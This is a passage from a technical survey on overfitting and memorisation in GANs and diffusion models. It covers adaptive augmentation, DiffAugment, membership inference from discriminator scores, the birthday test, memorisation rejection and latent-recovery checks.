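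### The overfitting signal and the adjustment rule

The best value of p depends on the dataset. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation worked best. With 10,000, high values of p helped less, and with 140,000 (the full set plus mirror images) every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Karras and colleagues therefore adjust p during training according to how much the discriminator seems to be overfitting. They tried two signals, both calculated from raw scores averaged over four batches of 64 images:

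$$r_v = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{real}} - \bar{s}_{\text{held}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{real}} - \bar{s}_{\text{gen}}}, \qquad r_t = \overline{\operatorname{sign}(s_{\text{real}})}$$

Here s is the discriminator's raw score, a bar marks an average, and the subscripts stand for training, held-out and generated images. The ratio r_v measures how far the average score for held-out images lies from the training average towards the generated average. It is 0 if held-out images score like training images and 1 if they score like generated ones. For example, if the average scores are 3 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −3 for generated images, r_v is 4/6, or about 0.67.

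Calculating r_v requires setting aside some real images, which is a drawback when there are few. r_t uses only training images. It is the share with positive scores minus the share with negative scores, so the target value of 0.6 corresponds to 80% positive.

The rule for p is simple:

1. Start with p = 0.
2. After every four batches, calculate r_t.
3. If r_t is above 0.6, raise p by a small fixed amount. If it is below 0.6, lower p by the same amount, but never below 0.
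4. Choose the amount so that p could go from 0 to 1 in about 500,000 images, which works out at roughly 0.0005 per adjustment.

Unlike r_v, r_t can be high without overfitting, because a discriminator that has memorised nothing can still give almost every training image a positive score if the generated images are poor. In practice, this ambiguity didn't do much harm. Both signals gave better results than the best fixed p, which tended to be too high early in training and too low later.

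With ADA, FID no longer rose late in training in the main FFHQ experiments, and the gradients reaching the generator stayed detailed. With only 2,000 faces, however, p climbed past the safe limit, and FID began to get worse once p passed about 0.5. Karras and colleagues concluded that the transformations weren't powerful enough for so little data. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) says ADA ended overfitting even on small datasets, which is a little too strong for the smallest ones.

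ADA also helped on datasets that researchers hadn't considered small. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and class labels, it lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 6.96 to 3.49, and changes to the architecture reduced it further to 2.42. The previous record was 5.59.

### DiffAugment and the simpler alternatives

Zhao and colleagues developed DiffAugment at about the same time, and two other groups independently arrived at similar ideas. DiffAugment also transforms every image the discriminator receives, but with a fixed set of transformations: colour changes, shifts, and cutout, which masks a random square. The transformations have to be differentiable (the "Diff" in the name) because the generator's gradient passes back through them.

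They tested what happens if one leaves out part of the procedure, using BigGAN and all of CIFAR-10:

| Images augmented | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only in the discriminator's updates | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images in both networks' updates | 8.59 |

In the second row, the generator learned to reproduce the masked squares and odd colours. The third row is the worst because the two networks were effectively trained on different images. In a version of this setup that used only shifts, the discriminator classified over 90% of augmented images correctly but recognised fewer than 10% of unaltered generated images as generated. The generator was updated on unaltered images, and because the discriminator already classified most of these as real, the generator received little useful information.

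Making the discriminator less able to memorise is less effective than augmentation. Karras and colleagues found that shrinking it was generally harmful and didn't prevent overfitting. When Zhao and colleagues trained BigGAN on 10% of CIFAR-10, cutting both networks to a quarter of their channels lowered FID from 39.78 to 29.02, but DiffAugment lowered it to 22.40 with the full-size networks. For StyleGAN2 on the same data, the best of a wide range of gradient penalties gave an FID of 26.87, compared with 14.50 for DiffAugment.

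### Identifying the training images from their scores

An overfitted discriminator can reveal which images were in the training set, which matters if they are medical scans or private photographs. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) showed in *LOGAN* how easy this can be. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the discriminator and a pool of candidate images, and knows the number n of training images. Without any further training, the attacker scores every candidate with the discriminator and guesses that the n with the highest scores were in the training set.

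Hayes and colleagues trained three kinds of GAN on about a tenth of CIFAR-10 and of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 face photographs. The table gives the share of the attacker's picks that were training images, after at most 400 epochs of training. BEGAN is a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder.

| Training set | Random guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN with a variational autoencoder | BEGAN |
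|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, random 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| LFW, ten most photographed people | 12% | 98% | 97% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 10% | 100% | 80% | 19% |

The random subsets are the better test of memorisation. In the middle row, the training set contains different people from the rest of the pool, so a discriminator could score well by recognising the people without memorising particular photographs. The training sets were also small, at about 1,300 faces and 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, so we shouldn't expect perfect identification for a GAN trained on a million photographs. BigGAN's discriminator would still help an attacker considerably, because it classified 98% of training photographs as real but only about half of the others.

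The attack can succeed even if the average scores of training and held-out images are the same. Suppose every training image scores 0.5, while half of the held-out images score 0.1 and half score 0.9. The generalisation gap, measured on the scores themselves, is zero. Picking the highest scores would fail, but an attacker who knew the pattern could identify every training image. Shateri and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much the two score distributions overlap. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which for distributions a and b over a list of possible scores is

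$$BC = \sum_s \sqrt{a(s)\,b(s)}$$

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap, as in this example.

A discriminator can leak information about its training data even if the generator hasn't overfitted. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) makes this point about the LOGAN attack, and it suggests releasing the generator without the discriminator as an easy precaution. This prevents the most direct attack, but others remain. Hayes and colleagues also trained a GAN on images from the target generator and ranked the candidates with its discriminator. About 40% of the picks were correct for the random LFW subset and 37% for CIFAR-10, so some information about the training set had reached the generated images, though this doesn't show that the generator copied training images. Ranking the candidates by their average pixel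 distance to generated images did no better than guessing.

### A decline that augmentation did not stop

A rising FID combined with a confident discriminator can have causes other than overfitting. Li and colleagues tried both standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator on the ROAD run whose FID worsened while the critic's margin, the gap between its average real and generated scores, stayed at about 5. The best FID was 14.54 without augmentation, 14.46 with DiffAugment and 14.38 with ADA, and FID still worsened late in training. The improvement of about 1% with ADA is small enough to be noise by the standard that Dufour and colleagues recommend.

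ROAD's critic has three stages. A frozen, pretrained image encoder turns an image into a list of features, a random mixing recombines those features, and trainable layers produce the scores. Researchers usually draw the random mixing once and keep it for the whole run. When Li and colleagues swapped newly drawn mixings into six checkpoints from between 5,000 and 30,000 steps, without retraining anything, the margin fell from about 5 to about 0.

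They concluded that the generator and critic had co-adapted to one particular mixing. A random mixing amplifies some differences between real and generated images and weakens others. The weakened differences barely affect the critic's output, so the generator hardly corrects them. In their simplified model, the generator corrects a difference at a speed proportional to the square of its amplification, so a difference amplified a tenth as much takes a hundred times as long to correct.

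To fix this, they redrew the mixing every 5,000 steps and changed nothing else. After each redraw, the margin dropped towards zero and then recovered as the critic adjusted. The best FID improved to 12.08, and the late decline disappeared.

The swap test alone is weak evidence for co-adaptation. The critic's trainable layers had only received features from one mixing, so replacing it would probably have disrupted them even in a healthy run. In a more specific test, Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to separate real from generated images, using the mixed features as input. From 2,500 steps onwards, the classifiers did this less well with the original mixing than with a new one. The generator had apparently removed the differences that the original mixing revealed and left others in place.

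The failure of augmentation also counts against overfitting, though not decisively, since ADA has limits too. Redrawing the mixing did help, but this result is harder to interpret because a new mixing also changes the features the critic might use to recognise its training images. Comparing the critic's scores on training and held-out photographs would better distinguish overfitting from co-adaptation to the mixing. The held-out photographs should score lower if the critic has overfitted, whereas co-adaptation gives no reason to expect a difference.

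## What keeps a generator from copying its training set, and when it copies

If a discriminator classifies only its training images as real, the generator can fool it best by reproducing them. Yet many researchers have compared generated images with the nearest training images and found no copies. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (Yazici, Foo and colleagues, 2020) lists several such checks, including one on BigGAN, whose discriminator recognised nearly all its training photographs.

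### The training set as the optimum

Against an ideal discriminator, the generator learns to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its output and the training images, rather than the true distribution. This divergence is smallest when the generator produces only the training images, each equally often. A generator that sampled perfectly from the true distribution would have a divergence of log 2, the largest possible value.

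The Wasserstein distance has the same problem. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved this for a high-dimensional normal distribution whose points typically lie about 1 unit from the centre. Unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, the training set is at least 1.1 units away from the distribution it came from. A generator that stores the training set is therefore closer to the training data (a distance near 0) than a perfect generator is (a distance above 1).

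A neural network can't reach this optimum exactly. Its output changes continuously with the latent code, so some codes between those for two different training images must produce intermediate images. But the network can come close by making these transitions very narrow.

Four features of GAN training might keep the generator away from the optimum. The generator has no direct access to the training images, it receives new latent codes at every step, the discriminator has limited capacity, and the discriminator keeps changing. Theory and small experiments support the explanations based on new codes and limited capacity, but the other two are mostly conjecture.

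### Diffusion models, which have an error for every image

Diffusion models also have the training set as their optimum, but their loss measures an error on each training image. In a typical setup, one adds noise to a training image, the network estimates the original, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. If the training images x₁, …, xₙ were the only possible originals, the best estimate from a noisy image y would be a weighted average of them:

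$$\hat x(y) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the noise level σ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image. An image whose squared distance is larger by 20σ² gets only about 1/22,000 of the nearest one's weight. A network that minimised the training loss perfectly would therefore produce only training images.

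In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) followed how this happens during training. They trained diffusion models with about half a billion parameters on subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

With 16,384 training images, the training and validation losses first fell together. Copying began at about the point when the two losses diverged. The model at that point had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. By the end of training, about 1% of the images it generated were copies and its FID had risen. With the smaller training sets, the share of copies rose as high as 100%. The time until copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images.

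In another experiment, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and given the same starting noise produced nearly identical faces until copying began. After that, each model's faces moved towards its own training set. Both models had evidently learned about faces in general before they began copying.

An ordinary GAN has no validation curve to give this warning. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019), Webster, Rabin and colleagues easily detected overfitting in a generator trained without an adversary but could not detect it in GANs.

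Even where a validation curve exists, it can miss memorisation. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) studied rectified flow models, relatives of diffusion models that learn straight paths from noise to images. The gap between training and validation loss was a poor measure of how much these models had memorised. They could identify training images much better from the model's errors halfway along the path, corrected for each image's complexity. Training less often on points near the middle of the path reduced memorisation while preserving image quality.

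### Learning only through the discriminator

Yazici and colleagues cite a suggestion by Bousquet, Livni and Moran that GANs may not memorise because the generator learns from the discriminator's feedback rather than from the images. The experiment by Yazici and colleagues is evidence against this.

They trained small convolutional GANs with the non-saturating loss on 12,800 32-by-32-pixel images at a time. They drew 12,800 latent codes once and reused them throughout, rather than drawing new ones at each step. They also used very large batches so that each update depended less on chance. The table gives the average pixel difference between a generated image and the nearest training image, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

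| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed codes, batches of 3,200 | 1.55 | 4.90 | 6.39 |
| Fixed codes, batches of 800 | 3.05 | 8.04 | 10.70 |
| Fixed codes, batches of 200 | 7.43 | 24.47 | 27.81 |
| Fixed codes, batches of 50 | 9.06 | 28.31 | 32.84 |
| Fixed codes plus noise, batches of 3,200 | 6.09 | 34.39 | 35.56 |

With the largest batches and no noise, the generated images were almost indistinguishable from training images. Yazici and colleagues also searched for the generated image nearest to each training image and found average differences of 1.55, 4.88 and 6.57. The generator had therefore copied nearly the whole training set, with almost no mode collapse.

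The discriminator's gradient can thus carry enough information for the generator to reproduce thousands of images. Having only indirect access to the data may slow copying, but doesn't prevent it. The experiment also shows that a fairly small generator can store a dataset of this size, and that mode collapse isn't inevitable with the non-saturating loss.

However, the experiment tested each generator only on the codes used in training. It doesn't show what the generators would have produced from new codes, which they would receive in normal use.

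### Fresh latent codes

Ordinary training almost never repeats a latent code, so to copy in normal use, the generator has to turn codes it has never received into training images. In *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018) treat this as a learning problem in which the latent codes are the training examples.

Suppose the generator has learned to output training images for every code used so far. Nagarajan and colleagues considered how much its rate of copying could drop on new codes. In the worst case, the drop is at least of the order of

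$$\frac{\text{number of training images}}{\text{number of latent codes used}}$$

minus a term that shrinks as the number of codes grows. A guarantee of copying therefore requires a number of codes at least proportional to the size of the training set. They argue that learning to produce realistic new images needn't require more codes as the dataset grows, so the generator can learn this first. The proof depends on technical assumptions about the generator, and it limits only what one can guarantee. A particular generator might copy after fewer codes.

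They also tested the idea on a dataset of seven points. They fixed a set of codes, trained until each code produced one of the seven points, and then tried new codes. With few fixed codes, the outputs from new codes formed a single blob covering all seven points. With more, they formed a ring, and with about 50,000, they fell on the seven points.

Nagarajan and colleagues estimated this at roughly 5,000 codes per point and extrapolated that a dataset of 50,000 images would need about 10⁸ codes. A GAN trained for 100,000 generator steps with 64 codes per step uses only 6.4 million. The extrapolation is very rough, since a photograph may need many more or many fewer codes than one of the seven points.

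The last row of the table above supports the same explanation. For that row, Yazici and colleagues added random noise to the fixed codes during training but tested the generator on the original codes. For CIFAR-10, the average difference from the nearest training image rose from 4.90 to 34.39, a larger increase than when they cut the batch size to 50.

Fresh codes delay copying, but the theory implies that copying gets stronger as training continues. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest stopping before the generator has received too many codes, or training for longer on a fixed set of codes that isn't too large. The second suggestion is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' finding that fixed codes led to copying, because a generator can reproduce training images from the fixed codes and still produce new images from other codes, as in the seven-point experiment.

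### A discriminator that keeps changing

Yazici and colleagues suggest that random variation between batches makes copying harder late in training. At first, the generated images differ from the real ones far more than one batch differs from another. As the generator gets closer to the training set, the differences between batches become the larger of the two. The discriminator then picks up superficial features of the current batch, and the generator keeps adjusting to these instead of settling on the training images.

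This would explain why smaller batches led to less copying in their experiment. But they didn't measure what the discriminator was responding to, and batch size affects training in other ways too. The discriminator also kept changing in the runs where the generator copied nearly everything, so these changes alone don't prevent copying.

In toy experiments with a fixed set of codes, Nagarajan and colleagues found that larger generator batches led to less copying on new codes, the opposite of what Yazici and colleagues found on the training codes. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of networks to generalise better when trained with small batches, which here means copying on more of the codes that the generator wasn't trained on. This explanation is also tentative, because the results varied considerably between runs.

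### A discriminator of limited capacity

Reproducing the training set is the generator's unique optimum only if the discriminator can recognise any individual image. A weaker discriminator might measure only an image's average brightness and output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. If the generator can output only 1,000 real photographs, chosen at random, then with 95% probability the share of them above the threshold is within 4.3 percentage points of the share among all real photographs, whatever the threshold. This discriminator can therefore barely distinguish the generator's output from the full variety of real photographs.

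Arora and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks. They defined the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average score that any discriminator of a given size can find. (They also covered other GAN losses.) For a discriminator with p parameters, the distance measured on m examples from each distribution is, with high probability, within ε of the true distance if

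$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here c is a constant, Δ bounds the size of the quantities being averaged, and L and L_φ bound how sharply the scores and the loss can change. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters.

If the training set is this large, the discriminator's training and held-out scores agree closely. The same theorem implies that a generator able to produce only m different images can be within ε of the true distribution by this measure. So the two scores can agree while the generator's distribution is badly wrong. *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues, 2018) says that such a GAN may have learned only a very coarse approximation of the data.

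A generator trained against such a discriminator can still copy, but it gains little by doing so. The m images could come from the training set, but m other real photographs chosen at random would fool the discriminator about as well, and so would a generator with much more varied output.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) that if the set of possible discriminators is small enough, the distance between real and generated data measured on the training set will be close to the distance measured on held-out data, however large the generator is. But a weaker discriminator misses more differences between real and generated data. Yu Bai and colleagues proved in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) that this trade-off is sometimes less severe, because a discriminator designed to detect the faults of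 a particular kind of generator can, in principle, let that generator learn the full distribution from a manageable number of examples.

The theorem probably has little bearing on the largest GANs. It applies when there are at least roughly as many training examples as discriminator parameters, but BigGAN's discriminator had far more parameters than there were training photographs. The discriminator also scored training and validation photographs very differently, which couldn't happen if the theorem applied. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain why researchers found no copies among BigGAN's samples.

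### The birthday test

To find out whether real GANs produce only a limited number of images, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Duplicates among a generator's samples can likewise reveal how many different images it produces:

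1. Generate a batch of M images.
2. Let a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and check for duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often duplicates occur.

If the generator produces N images with equal probability, and N is much larger than M, the chance of at least one duplicate is about

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right)$$

If a batch of M samples drawn from N equally likely images has a 1/2 chance of containing a duplicate, N is about M²/(2 log 2). For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 samples contained a duplicate at least half the time. With M = 400, the formula gives about 115,000 images. Arora and Zhang used the simpler estimate M², which gives 160,000. Both figures are below the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training set.

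With N = 115,000, the formula gives an 83% chance of a duplicate in a batch of 640. Arora and Zhang found one about 90% of the time, which is reasonably close for a test that relies on human judgement.

Other GANs needed very different batch sizes before a duplicate was likely. ALI, which trains an encoder alongside the generator, needed 1,000 faces, which corresponds to about a million images by the paper's estimate and 720,000 by the formula. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 500 images for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars and frogs. A batch of 50 corresponds to about 1,800 equally likely images, fewer than the 6,000 in each class of the dataset.

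The nearest training images looked clearly different from the duplicates, so these generators had lost variety without memorising. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the DCGAN's discriminator, the estimated number of images grew almost in proportion to its size before levelling off. This matches the theory, though they called the experiment crude.

*Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2018) presents the test again and proves that adding an encoder, as in ALI, doesn't guarantee variety either. ALI's better result may therefore depend on how training happened to go.

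The estimates assume that all images are equally likely. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a batch of 20 would still contain a duplicate 61% of the time. In practice, Arora and Zhang found the same noise pattern spoiling 43 images in a batch of 900 bedrooms from a DCGAN. They reasonably argue that such uneven output is itself a failure, but it means the test doesn't strictly count the images a generator can produce.

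A continuous generator also almost never repeats an image exactly, so the result depends on what people accept as a duplicate. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) points out that visual inspection avoids false positives. The computer may still miss duplicates, which would make the estimate too high. The test didn't work on variational autoencoders because their samples were too blurry to compare.

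Mądry and colleagues describe evidence of limited variety that doesn't depend on spotting duplicates. In one comparison, a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of GAN images did no better than one trained on a few hundred real images.

### Copying on small datasets

Feng, Guo and colleagues showed in *When Do GANs Replicate?* (2021) that GANs can copy training images without any change to the training procedure. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images from three datasets of celebrity faces, flowers and bedrooms. They then generated 1,024 images from each model and counted those that nearly matched a training image pixel by pixel. This test is strict because it would usually miss a shifted or recoloured copy.

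On small subsets, the GANs produced almost exact copies. Copying became rarer as the subsets grew, but it persisted at larger sizes for some combinations of GAN and dataset than for others. Feng and colleagues also estimated each subset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. The share of copies fell exponentially as this number increased.

The formula that Feng and colleagues fit gives a power-law decline with dataset size, although they describe this decline as exponential too. In their fit, the number of images N grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, so the share of copies is proportional to N^(−k) for some positive k. Each doubling of the dataset therefore divides the share of copies by the same factor. An exponential decline would be much faster for large datasets, so the difference matters when using the fit to plan how many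 images to collect.

The curves fit well, but each has three adjustable parameters and at most five points. Predicting results for a new combination of GAN and dataset from its smallest subset is a harder test. Predictions of the share of copies were typically off by 2.4 percentage points using intrinsic dimension and 4.6 using dataset size. Predictions of the dataset size needed for a given share of copies were less reliable. They were typically off by about 1,600 images, but by nearly 15 million for BigGAN on bedrooms.

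People also rated the images. In three of the six combinations, ratings were high on the smallest subsets, dropped on medium ones and rose again on larger ones. The high ratings on the smallest subsets went to copies of training images, so attractive samples from a GAN trained on few images should be checked against the training set.

A small dataset doesn't always lead to copying. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) describes GANs with three generators and three discriminators, trained on 1,024-dimensional points from a mixture of three Gaussians. The GANs trained on fewer points produced samples farther from the training set. Some increase is natural, because a smaller training set leaves larger gaps between its points, but copies would have brought the distance close to zero. Together with the rise in FID that Karras and colleagues found on small sets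 of faces, this suggests that a shortage of data can make a generator worse without making it copy.

### Memorisation rejection

Data augmentation reduces overfitting in the discriminator but doesn't necessarily reduce copying. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) compared three GANs on CIFAR-10. BigGAN with DiffAugment had the best FID, but its samples were also the most suspiciously close to the training images.

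One remedy changes only the generator's updates. Before each update, it compares the generated images with the training set, using features from the Inception classifier. If an image is closer to its nearest training image than a chosen threshold, the method discards it and draws another. The discriminator still receives all the generated images, but the generator learns only from those that are not too close to the training set, so it continues to improve its less realistic images.

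Bai and colleagues describe this as early stopping for individual images. It can suit a dataset better than a single stopping time because a GAN learns some parts faster than others. In their experiments, the GAN learned cars and ships more easily than birds and frogs, and it also memorised the easier classes more. Rejection affected these classes most and barely changed those the GAN hadn't memorised.

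With BigGAN, thresholds up to 0.13 reduced memorisation without noticeably worsening FID. Higher thresholds reduced memorisation further but lowered quality, and some remained even at 0.16. A suggested starting point for the threshold is the average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour in the training set, which was 0.15 for CIFAR-10. Searching for nearest neighbours roughly doubled the training time.

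To check whether the generator had only learned to avoid the particular features used for rejection, Bai and colleagues repeated the measurements with features from other classifiers, and memorisation still fell. The measured amount depended on which held-out images they used for comparison, but higher thresholds reduced it in every case. The generator can still produce images just beyond the threshold, and the method doesn't filter images produced after training, so it doesn't guarantee that a private photograph won't appear in recognisable form.

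## Searching the generator for training images

Memorisation rejection takes a generated image and looks for the nearest training image, whereas the standard overfitting check measures how accurately the model can reproduce a real image. An autoencoder provides this reconstruction error directly, but a plain GAN has no encoder to turn a real image into a latent code.

Some GANs, such as ALI, train an encoder that maps images to latent codes, but Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, warn that this encoder may overfit. If it finds good codes for training images and poor ones for held-out images, the reconstruction errors of the two sets will differ even if the generator can produce both equally well. Creswell and Bharath therefore search for each image's code directly.

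### Latent recovery

The search, known as latent recovery, works like training with the roles of the weights and the code reversed:

1. Freeze the generator's weights and pick a random code z.
2. Generate G(z) and compute its squared pixel difference from the target image x.
3. Follow the gradient of this error back through the generator to z, and adjust z to reduce the error.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling.

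If the search succeeds, the result is the recovery error

$$e(x) = \min_z \lVert G(z) - x\rVert^2$$

The recovery error is the squared distance from the target to the nearest image the generator can make. Suppose images have only two pixels and the generator turns a code z into the image (z, z). For the target (3, 1), the best code is 2, which gives the image (2, 2) and an error of 1 + 1 = 2. For the target (2, 2), the error is zero because the generator can make that image exactly.

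Creswell and Bharath used the search to find out what a generator has failed to learn. One GAN trained on pictures of shoes reconstructed red shoes without their laces. They also concluded that a WGAN trained on handwritten characters had overfitted, because it only partly reconstructed characters from alphabets outside its training set. That conclusion needs a comparison with reconstructions of training characters, since a generator that reconstructs all characters badly would give the same result.

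### The comparison on celebrity faces

*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* makes this comparison for several kinds of model. Webster and colleagues trained three pure GANs on 26,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits. These were a DCGAN, a progressive GAN (PGGAN), which starts with small images and adds layers for larger ones, and a residual network with a gradient penalty from Mescheder and colleagues. They compared these GANs with three models that train on a reconstruction error:

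- GLO, or generative latent optimisation, has no discriminator. It pairs every training image with a code and trains the generator to reproduce each image from its own code.
- A plain autoencoder.
- AEGAN, an autoencoder with an adversarial loss added.

Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017) introduced GLO in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* to find out how much of GANs' success came from adversarial training and how much from network architecture. Their version also adjusts the codes during training, while Webster and colleagues kept the codes fixed and used the DCGAN architecture for the generator.

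For the GANs and GLO, they searched for codes with L-BFGS, an optimiser that typically needed about 50 steps where ordinary gradient descent needed about 500. They summarised the errors on each set of images by the median, and defined the normalised gap as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{median error on held-out images} - \text{median error on training images}}{\text{median error on held-out images}}$$

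The PGGAN's median error was 0.0331 on training images and 0.0339 on held-out ones, a gap of about 2%. For GLO trained on 128 images, the medians were 0.0010 and 0.0330, a gap of 97%.

They also applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distributions of errors. It finds the largest difference, across all error levels, between the shares of training and held-out images with errors below that level. The p-value is the probability that two random samples from a single distribution would differ at least that much. Webster and colleagues counted a p-value below 1% as overfitting.

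| Model | 128 images | 1,024 images | 8,192 images | 26,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97% | 76% | 17.5% | 4% |
| Autoencoder | 97% | 94% | 76% | – |
| AEGAN | 90% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| DCGAN | – | – | – | 2% |
| PGGAN | – | – | – | 2% |
| Residual GAN | – | – | – | 1% |

The table gives the normalised gap for each number of training images. With 8,192 images or fewer, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁷. With 26,000, every p-value was above 0.1, so the test detected no overfitting in any model. FID did not detect even GLO's memorisation of small sets.

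Adding an adversarial loss to the autoencoder cut the gap at 8,192 images from 76% to 16%. Part of the reduction comes from the way the gap is normalised. AEGAN's reconstruction error on training images was about nine times the plain autoencoder's, and when the error is larger on both sets, the same difference between them gives a smaller percentage gap. The difference between the two medians fell by less than half, from 0.025 to 0.014.

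An earlier version of the paper also tested CycleGAN, which translates images from one collection into the style of another and trains partly on how well it can translate them back. With 4,096 faces, its gap was 26%. For CycleGAN and both autoencoders, the errors were measured using the models' own encoders rather than a search. Creswell and Bharath's objection applies here, because some of the overfitting may be in the encoder. GLO has no encoder, so its large gaps are better evidence that a generator can memorise.

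### Dataset size and fixed codes

Webster and colleagues concluded that pure GANs appear to generalise well, unlike models trained with a reconstruction loss. But the difference may instead come from dataset size. They couldn't train good GANs on small sets, so those cells in the table are empty, and they tested GANs only at the size where GLO and AEGAN also passed. At 26,000 images, the DCGAN had a gap of 1.8%, and GLO, with the same generator architecture, had a gap of 3.7%.

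A difference of two percentage points is well within the noise. On handwritten digits, the DCGAN's median error was about 9% lower for held-out digits than for training digits, and there is no reason to expect a generator to reproduce unseen images better than the ones it trained on. GLO trained on 32,768 bedroom photographs also did about 5% better on held-out ones.

GLO also differs from an ordinary GAN in using fixed codes. Yazici and colleagues trained GANs with fixed codes and large batches, and these GANs copied nearly all their 12,800 training images. A GAN trained with a purely adversarial loss can therefore memorise a set larger than the 8,192 images on which GLO had a clear gap. Isolating the effect of the loss would require comparing GLO with a GAN trained on the same number of images and with the same fixed codes.

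### When the search fails

The recovery error is a property of the generator only if the search finds the best code. The error usually has many local minima, where any small change to the code increases the error even though a much better code exists elsewhere.

Webster and colleagues measured how often the search reached an error below 0.1, which they considered a plausible reconstruction. For the PGGAN, it did so for 97% of training images and 96% of held-out ones. For the residual GAN, it succeeded on only 68% of training images, but on 98% when they restarted it ten times from different codes. If every attempt had an independent 32% chance of failure, all ten would fail for only about one in 90,000 images, so the remaining 2% suggests that some images are persistently harder to recover.

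The main comparison omitted restarts to save computation. Using the median limits the effect of failed searches but doesn't eliminate it. If 32% of searches fail, the median over all images is about the 74th percentile of the successful searches.

Running the search on the generator's own images is a useful check, because some code must reproduce each one exactly. The search couldn't recover any samples from a PGGAN trained on bedroom photographs, and Webster and colleagues excluded such networks from the analysis. They kept a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, although its median error was 0.0703 on its own samples, 0.0706 on training photographs and 0.0710 on held-out ones. The search apparently worked so poorly that these errors are almost no evidence of whether the generator can reproduce one set of photographs better than the other.

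The face results are better but still have this problem. The PGGAN's median error on its own samples was 0.0178, where a perfect search would give zero. That error is more than twenty times the difference between its training and held-out medians, which was about 0.0008. This difference is slightly larger than the 0.0006 for GLO on 8,192 images, which the test clearly flagged as overfitting, but GLO's errors were about a tenth the size, so a small difference was much easier to detect.

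### What a small gap can miss

The median error and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can both miss a generator that memorises only a few images. Suppose it can reproduce 1% of its training images exactly and treats the rest like held-out ones. The median barely changes, and the test could find a difference of at most about one percentage point. Detecting that difference at the 1% significance level would take roughly 53,000 images of each kind, twice as many as the whole training set contains. Inspecting the training images with the lowest errors would be a more sensitive check for this kind of memorisation.

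The search also finds images that a generator can produce but rarely does. A generator that turned 99% of its codes into training images, but could produce any other face from the remaining 1%, would show no gap. In the extreme case of an invertible generator, every image has an exact code, so every error is zero. To rule this out for their GANs, Webster and colleagues searched for slightly distorted faces. The PGGAN's median error rose from 0.033 to 0.047, so it could not reproduce arbitrary images.

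Other generators can reconstruct images unlike their training data. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) reports reasonably good reconstructions of cats, dogs, cars and paintings from a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. A low error on a training photograph is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless held-out photographs have clearly higher errors.

In *Out-of-Sample Testing for GANs*, Sánchez-Martín, Olmos and Perez-Cruz (2019) found that unrestricted searches often end at codes the generator would practically never receive. If a code consists of 256 draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum of their squares is nearly always close to 256. For almost all the CIFAR-10 images they tried, the best code had a much larger sum. They recommend limiting the sum to the number of draws, although this made the reconstructions somewhat worse, especially for long codes. Their GAN reconstructed test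 images as well as training images, which agrees with the results on faces. But a GAN could copy training images from typical codes and still reconstruct held-out images from very unlikely ones. An unrestricted search would miss this, because detecting it requires an estimate of how likely the generator is to produce each image.

A low recovery error also doesn't mean that a model produces good samples. GLO trained on 26,000 faces reconstructed held-out faces with about an eighth of the PGGAN's error. But *Generative Latent Implicit Conditional Optimization when Learning from Small Sample* (2020) describes the relatively low quality of images generated from new codes as perhaps GLO's main weakness.

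### Guessing membership from the recovery error

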